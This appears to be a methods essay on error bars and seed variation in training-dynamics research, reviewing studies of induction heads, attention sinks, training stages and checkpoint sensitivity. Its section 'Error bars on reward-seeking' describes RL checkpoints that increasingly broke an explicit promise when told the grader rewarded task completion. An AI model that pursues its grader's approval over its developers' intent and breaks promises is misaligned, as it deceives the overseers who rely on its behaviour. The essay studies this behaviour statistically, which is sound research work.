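- Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, divided the training of two small transformers into stages.
- Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, dated the appearance of several kinds of attention head in three language models.
- Wang, Tang and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, measured how well a network's recent weight changes predict its next ones.
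- Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, tested whether checkpoints that look alike also respond alike when something disturbs their training.
- Javidnia (2026), in *Functional compatibility as a determinant of persistent neural learning*, studied when a network can learn something new without damaging what it already does.
- Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, measured how much a tiny change to a checkpoint alters the training that follows.
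- Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether a model became more inclined to please its grader during reinforcement learning.

| Study | Runs and checkpoints | What the intervals resample | What the evidence is about | Does the wording stay within it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | Many models, compared across sizes, not seeds | No interval for the dates | These models | Mostly |
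| Hoogland and colleagues | One main run in each of two settings, plus other seeds | No interval for the stage boundaries | These runs, with similar stages in others | Yes |
| Xu | Three models, one run each, about ten checkpoints per run | Nothing across runs | These three runs | In the limitations, but not in all the findings |
| Wang and colleagues | Two language-model runs with 123 checkpoints each, 30 image-model runs with five | Nothing; counts of agreeing checkpoints or runs | These runs | Counts by run do, counts by checkpoint suggest more |
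| Truong | 20 runs in ten pairs, 114 checkpoints | Pairs of runs | The recipe | Yes |
| Javidnia | Five runs in each of three systems, 50 checkpoints per run | Runs, through a $t$ interval | Each system's recipe | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues | Three runs of a small model, one continuation of a larger one | Whole runs, in the comparison across seeds | These runs | In the appendix, but not in the conclusion |
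| Højmark and colleagues | Several checkpoints of one run | Evaluation samples | Fine-tuned copies of these checkpoints | Mostly, apart from a forecast about future models |

### Phase changes and stages

Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads formed abruptly, at the same time as a bump in the loss curve, in their models of every size with more than one layer. They reported the timing as a range of token counts covering many curves, but did not give an uncertainty interval for each model or estimate how much the timing varies between seeds.

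In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) called the match between induction heads and the bump an "interesting coincidence" and wrote that relatively little was known about how the heads emerge. Aoyama and colleagues, Baherwani and colleagues, and Howe have since added to what is known by comparing several seeds.

Hoogland and colleagues replaced judgement by eye with a rule. They tracked the local learning coefficient, which is lower when the weights can change in more ways without raising the loss. Their estimate at weights $w^*$ is

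$$\hat\lambda(w^*)=n\beta\big[\mathrm{E}\,\ell_n(w)-\ell_n(w^*)\big],$$

where $\ell_n$ is the loss on $n$ examples and $\beta$ is a constant. A sampler moves randomly around $w^*$, and the bracket is the average rise in loss that it finds. They smoothed the resulting curve, calculated its slope against the logarithm of training time, and placed a stage boundary wherever the slope came close to zero. This gave five stages for their language model, with previous-token heads forming in the third and induction heads in the fourth.

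The boundaries depend on the smoothing. Suppose a metric rises by 1 per checkpoint and has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Without smoothing, the measured value would drop from one checkpoint to the next 24% of the time, so the rule would mark plateaus throughout a steady climb. The boundaries also depend on the axis unless the slope is exactly zero. On a logarithmic axis, the same drift per step is 100 times as steep at step 50,000 as at step 500, so it might count as a plateau early in training but not later.

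We could estimate part of the uncertainty by rerunning the sampler on the same checkpoints and repeating the smoothing and the search for boundaries. Resampling the residuals around the smoothed curve would also account for fluctuation within the run. We would need new seeds to measure how much the boundaries vary between runs of the same recipe. Hoogland and colleagues are careful to say that their stages are specific to these runs and that other seeds gave similar divisions.

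The central claim is that most stages coincide with changes in the model's structure and behaviour. But the stages cover all of training, so every change has to fall in one of them. A stricter test would check whether changes start near stage boundaries. Suppose a change counts as a match if it starts within 5% of the axis length on either side of a boundary. Four boundaries then cover up to 40% of the axis. With the full 40% covered, a metric that changes at a random time would match 40% of the time, and at least one of three independent metrics of this kind would match 78% of the time.

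The order in which the heads appear supports the study, since induction heads depend on previous-token heads. With several seeds, the permutation test for paired trajectories could check whether a run's boundaries match its own changes better than they match the changes in other runs.

### One run each of three models

Xu compared Pythia 1B with two models from other families, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The abstract reports ten checkpoints per model, but the paper lists nine, nine and eight.

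Besides induction heads, Xu tracked attention sinks, which are heads that put much of their attention on the first token whatever the text. A head counted as a sink if this was its strongest pattern and the first token received at least 30 times as much attention as it would under uniform attention. In OLMo, 19 of the 256 heads (7.4%) were sinks after 117 billion training tokens, and 180 (70.3%) were after 264 billion. Xu calls this a sharp phase transition and describes the rise in the other two models as gradual.

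The increase itself is well established for this run. Its sharpness is not, because the two checkpoints are 70,000 steps apart. Comparing the average speed of the rise in each model gives different answers on different axes:

| Model | Tokens, billions | Share of heads that are sinks | Points per doubling of tokens | Points per billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 117 to 264 | 7.4% to 70.3% | 54 | 0.43 |
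| OLMoE 1B-7B | 20 to 104 | 3.5% to 42.2% | 16 | 0.46 |
| Pythia 1B | 6 to 21 | 10.9% to 29.7% | 11 | 1.28 |

OLMo's rise is by far the fastest on a logarithmic axis, but per billion tokens, Pythia's "gradual" rise was three times as fast as OLMo's "sharp" one. If finer checkpoints showed that most of OLMo's change took only a few thousand steps, the change would be abrupt on both linear and logarithmic axes. Xu acknowledges that the underlying transition could be sharper or smoother than it appears at this checkpoint spacing.

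The threshold may also make the jump look larger than it is. If attention to the first token grows slowly in most heads at once, many can cross the 30-fold mark between the same two checkpoints. Plotting the average attention to the first token would test this without new training.

Xu also reports that in OLMo and OLMoE, induction heads formed 10 to 20 times earlier than sinks, measured in tokens. Induction heads counted as formed once there were at least three, and sinks once they made up at least half of all heads. OLMo reached the induction-head threshold between 10 and 23 billion tokens and the sink threshold between 117 and 264 billion, so the ratio could be anything from 5 to 26. OLMoE had already reached the induction-head threshold at its first public checkpoint, so its ratio is at least 5, with no upper limit.

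The order of these two milestones is well supported in both runs, but it doesn't show that induction began first. Three heads are about 1% of OLMo's total, a much lower threshold than half. The paper also reports OLMo's first sink at 10 billion tokens in one place and a sink share of zero up to 52 billion tokens in another. The evidence supports only the claim that sinks continued to spread long after the first few induction heads had formed. In Pythia, induction heads and the first 10% of sinks appeared at the same checkpoint. Public checkpoints at steps 1,000 and 2,000 fall between that checkpoint and the previous one the paper used, and might show which came first.

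Some findings need more training runs rather than more closely spaced checkpoints. Xu attributes the different curves of OLMo and OLMoE to architecture because, according to the paper, both were trained on the same corpus. With one run of each, the difference could also come from the seed or another part of the recipe, such as the number of training tokens (3.0 trillion for OLMo and 5.1 trillion for OLMoE).

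The paper also calls the absence of sinks in the first two layers an architectural property that held across "all 30 runs". These are 30 analyses of checkpoints from only three training runs. If we treat the three models as independent draws from a wider population, three out of three gives an exact 95% interval of 29% to 100% for the share of models with this property. Xu also cites an earlier observation of a similar pattern in Llama-2-7B, which adds a fourth case.

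The set of induction heads also changes during training. In every model, the first heads to pass the test for induction and the final ones had a Jaccard index of about a third. In OLMo, this is because the set grew from one head to three without losing any. In OLMoE, two of the strongest early heads fell from 165 and 156 times the uniform level to 3 and 1 times. These drops are too large to depend on the threshold, so heads did lose the induction pattern in that run. Xu expects other runs to lose different heads.

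To test whether such heads still mattered, Xu switched them off and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from switching off random heads in the same layers. Switching off one head, which finds earlier copies of the current token, lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, while switching off random heads lowered it by 0.48 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.48. The paper reports this as $z=-5.6$. The four to eight "seeds" behind that figure are random choices of control heads, not training seeds. Such a result would be almost impossible by chance under a normal distribution, but with so few controls a $t$ distribution is more appropriate. It gives a p-value of about 0.015 for four controls or 0.001 for eight, so the effect still looks real, though the result applies only to this checkpoint.

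Claims about early warnings have similar limits. In Pythia's strongest induction head, a measure of variation in the head's output rose sharply between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens. The head passed the test for induction between 1.07 and 6.3 billion. Xu reports a 12-fold lead, but given the gaps between checkpoints, it could be anywhere from 2-fold to 47-fold. The ten heads that showed this order came from three runs, and heads in the same run aren't independent.

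The limitations section says that the results describe "what these specific runs produced" and notes that six seeds of a 51-million-parameter model differed in which heads performed a given function. The same caution would also be useful in the abstract, which calls the pattern in the first two layers "an architectural property, not a learned outcome".

### Counting runs, not rows

Wang and colleagues found that some parameters, such as biases, change more predictably than the large weight matrices. This ordering held at all 246 of the Pythia checkpoints they compared, but those checkpoints come from only two training runs, with 123 from each. The exact 95% interval for how often the ordering holds would be 98.5% to 100% if the checkpoints were independent, but it is 16% to 100% if each run counts as one observation.

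Neighbouring measurements also share nine of their ten updates, because each uses the five updates before its checkpoint and the five after. The study also reports counts by run, which are more informative. The ordering held in all 32 runs on one measure and in 29 on another. Thirty of those runs trained image models with different architectures and optimizers, so these counts are evidence that the pattern holds across training recipes.

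Javidnia studied compatibility, the share of a gradient that remains after removing directions that would disturb protected behaviour. The experiments used three systems, with five seeds each, and seven learning rules. At each of 50 checkpoints per run, Javidnia varied compatibility over six levels while keeping nearly constant the amount the network could have learned without protection. This produced 31,500 results, which Javidnia rightly warns readers not to treat as independent.

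The analysis reduced them step by step:

1. At each checkpoint, fit the slope of retained learning against compatibility.
2. Average the 50 slopes from each run.
3. Calculate a $t$ interval with four degrees of freedom from the five averages.

For the main learning rule, the slope was 1.014 (1.010 to 1.017) in a convolutional image model, 1.001 (1.000 to 1.002) in an image transformer, and 0.965 (0.945 to 0.985) in a text model. Treating the 250 checkpoint slopes in a system as independent could have understated the standard error by a factor of up to seven. According to the paper, the results apply only to checkpoints where all six levels were achievable.

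The paper also reports an average over all 15 runs, 0.993 (0.980 to 1.006), and labels it descriptive. This label matters because the three systems differ by more than expected from their individual intervals. A $t$ interval computed from the three system averages would be 0.93 to 1.06, about five times as wide.

Truong bootstrapped by resampling whole training runs. The experiment had ten pairs of runs, each training a small transformer on modular addition. The two runs in a pair shared their initial weights and data order and differed only in weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. They weren't independent, so Truong resampled them together.

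At 114 checkpoints, Truong tripled the weight decay for 200 steps and compared the test loss after 500 steps with that of an undisturbed copy trained on the same batches. Truong repeated this three times with different batches to separate the variance in the response between checkpoints from the variance between repetitions at the same checkpoint. The variance between checkpoints made up 93.4% of the sum of the two, with a 95% interval of 89.4% to 96.7%. Bootstrap intervals from ten units tend to be too short, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, but a somewhat wider interval would still attribute most of the variance to differences between checkpoints.

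The same study shows that a result can hold within runs but fail between them. Fifteen measurements of the weights, activations and gradients helped predict how a checkpoint would respond compared with others in its own run. Truong then used them to match checkpoints from different runs that would respond alike, and the matches appeared to improve by 16%. But when Truong shuffled the extra information between runs as a control, 30% of the shuffles did at least as well. So a measurement that locates a checkpoint within its own run doesn't necessarily mean the same thing in another. Truong labels these later analyses development results because five of their 15 pairs had also been used to design the study.

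Liu and colleagues give a good example of how to report three runs. They made two copies of a checkpoint, changed the weights of one by a relative amount of 0.00001, and trained both on the same batches. In one run, copies made at step 2,000 disagreed on 35.7% of top predictions after 200 more steps, though their losses stayed close. Copies made at step 4,000 hardly diverged. In the other two seeds, the most sensitive checkpoints they selected were at steps 1,500 and 3,500, so the timing in one run would have been a poor guide to the others.

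One paper tested whether its sensitivity score improved predictions of divergence in a run the predictor hadn't seen. For early divergence, the score increased the average error by 4.1%, with an interval of 0.6% to 11.9%. The interval excludes zero, but three runs are too few for it to mean much, and the sign-flip test gave a p-value of 0.25, the smallest it can give with so few. The appendix calls these intervals descriptive and says the score had no consistent advantage over simple measures such as the learning rate. But the conclusion says, without that qualification, that the score predicts sensitivity.

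### Error bars on reward-seeking

Safety researchers increasingly use checkpoints from reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's outputs and training reinforces those that score well. Højmark and colleagues asked whether a model learns to pursue the grader's approval instead of what its developers intended. They call this reward-seeking. Ordinary tests can't easily detect it, because the two goals lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

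Researchers took checkpoints from one run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and had no safety training. They trained two copies of each checkpoint on synthetic documents with opposite claims. In one set, the grader rewards completing the task while the company's leadership prefers honesty, and in the other it is the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

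| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The error bars are 95% credible intervals based on about 300 evaluation samples per fine-tuned model. They show how much each percentage would vary if the researchers drew more samples from the same model. The gap grew by 62 points, far more than the sampling error of that growth, which is about ±9 points.

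The error bars leave out one form of refitting noise, the variation from fine-tuning new copies. Four fine-tuned models contribute to the 62 points. If each percentage varied across repeated fine-tunings with a standard deviation of 5 points, the uncertainty would rise to about ±22 points, and the growth would still be clear. The interval would not reach zero until the standard deviation was about 16 points. Repeating the fine-tuning a few times at both checkpoints would show whether it is close to that.

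A broader test used 14 coding evaluations, in which the documents made claims about preferences such as single or double quotation marks. The models again tended to side with the grader more as training went on. When the documents instead set other authorities against each other, such as users and developers, the models' balance between them stayed flat or changed comparatively little. This control makes it unlikely that later checkpoints were simply more responsive to documents in general.

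Each plotted difference for one evaluation combines six fine-tuned models, with about 300 samples from each. The models cover three coding preferences and two opposite claims about each preference, with one model per combination. The intervals again reflect variation across evaluation samples. They treat the 14 evaluations as fixed, although the strength of the trend varied between evaluations.

None of these intervals accounts for how results might differ in a second reinforcement-learning run. According to the abstract, reinforcement learning "can increase reward-seeking", and one run is enough to support that claim if the change is real. The paper also predicts that reward-seeking will increase in future models. That prediction is based on the argument that pleasing the grader works in many training environments, not on evidence from other runs.

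Evidence from a single run is less useful when the run looks safe. If one run showed no reward-seeking, the exact 95% interval for the share of runs that would show it would extend from 0% to 97.5%. A developer deciding whether to release a particular set of weights can test them directly and doesn't need to know what another seed would have produced. How the training recipe behaves across seeds matters when the developer plans to train the next model the same way.

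### When a run can't be repeated

Researchers who study large models can reply that repeating the training is too expensive. Xu says this even of models with a billion parameters. The expense explains why they don't train with more seeds, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty in their results.

Extra seeds take less compute when the change being studied happens early, because the runs can stop early too. Training ten new Pythia seeds to step 2,400, by which point induction heads should have formed according to Olsson and colleagues' timetable, would take 17% of the compute of one full run. Training three more OLMo seeds to 264 billion tokens would take 26% of a full OLMo run. The new runs would have to follow the full run's learning-rate schedule up to the stopping point, because compressing the schedule would change the training recipe. For a frontier model, even 17% of a full run may be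 too much compute.

Smaller replicas take less compute to train, so ten or more seeds may be feasible. Researchers can use them to find failures that a single run would miss and to test whether a method gives stable answers. Small replicas don't capture whatever changes with scale, including the variation between seeds. As with checkpoint noise, using their spread as an error bar for the full-size model means assuming a ratio between that spread and the spread across full-size runs. Researchers could check this assumption at an intermediate size.

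Another option is to branch several continuations from one checkpoint of the large run:

1. Save the weights, the optimizer's state and the position in the data.
2. Start several copies from that point, each with a new order for the remaining data.
3. Train them all past the change in question and compare the results.

The branches estimate only the variance that remains when this checkpoint is held fixed, so they don't measure how much separate runs already differ at the branching point.

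Repetitions at one checkpoint can leave out much of the variation. In Truong's experiment, their standard deviation was about 26% of the combined standard deviation after 500 steps. By 2,000 steps it was 68%, because the repetitions had more time to diverge. These figures are for the response to a disturbance and exclude some differences between runs, so they can't be used to estimate the combined standard deviation for other metrics.

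How closely copies agree also depends on the checkpoint they branch from. In Liu and colleagues' study, copies from the sensitive checkpoint disagreed on about 27% of top predictions after 1,000 steps, while copies from the stable one disagreed on 1% to 1.5%. Branches started late in training may agree closely and make the whole training recipe look more reliable than it is.

That dependence can help show when an outcome was decided. Run 5 in the fictitious experiment never formed an induction head. The team could restart it ten times from step 2,000 with new data orders. If eight branches formed the head, the failure probably depended on the data order after step 2,000. If none did, the exact 95% interval for the chance of success from that checkpoint would be 0% to 31%, and the cause would probably be in the first 2,000 steps. Repeating this from earlier checkpoints would narrow down when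 the run went wrong.

Branches can also receive the same batches and differ only in an intervention, as in the studies by Truong, Javidnia and Liu and colleagues. Most of the chance variation then cancels, so even one pair can give strong evidence of the intervention's effect from that checkpoint on those batches. The effect may differ at other checkpoints and in other runs.

A developer studying reward-seeking could restart reinforcement learning from the early checkpoint several times and repeat the fine-tuning test at the end of each branch. If reward-seeking rose in all four branches, the exact 95% interval for the share of such continuations in which it rises would be 40% to 100%. The branches would still share the pretrained model and the first part of reinforcement learning, so a tendency that began in either stage would appear in all of them.
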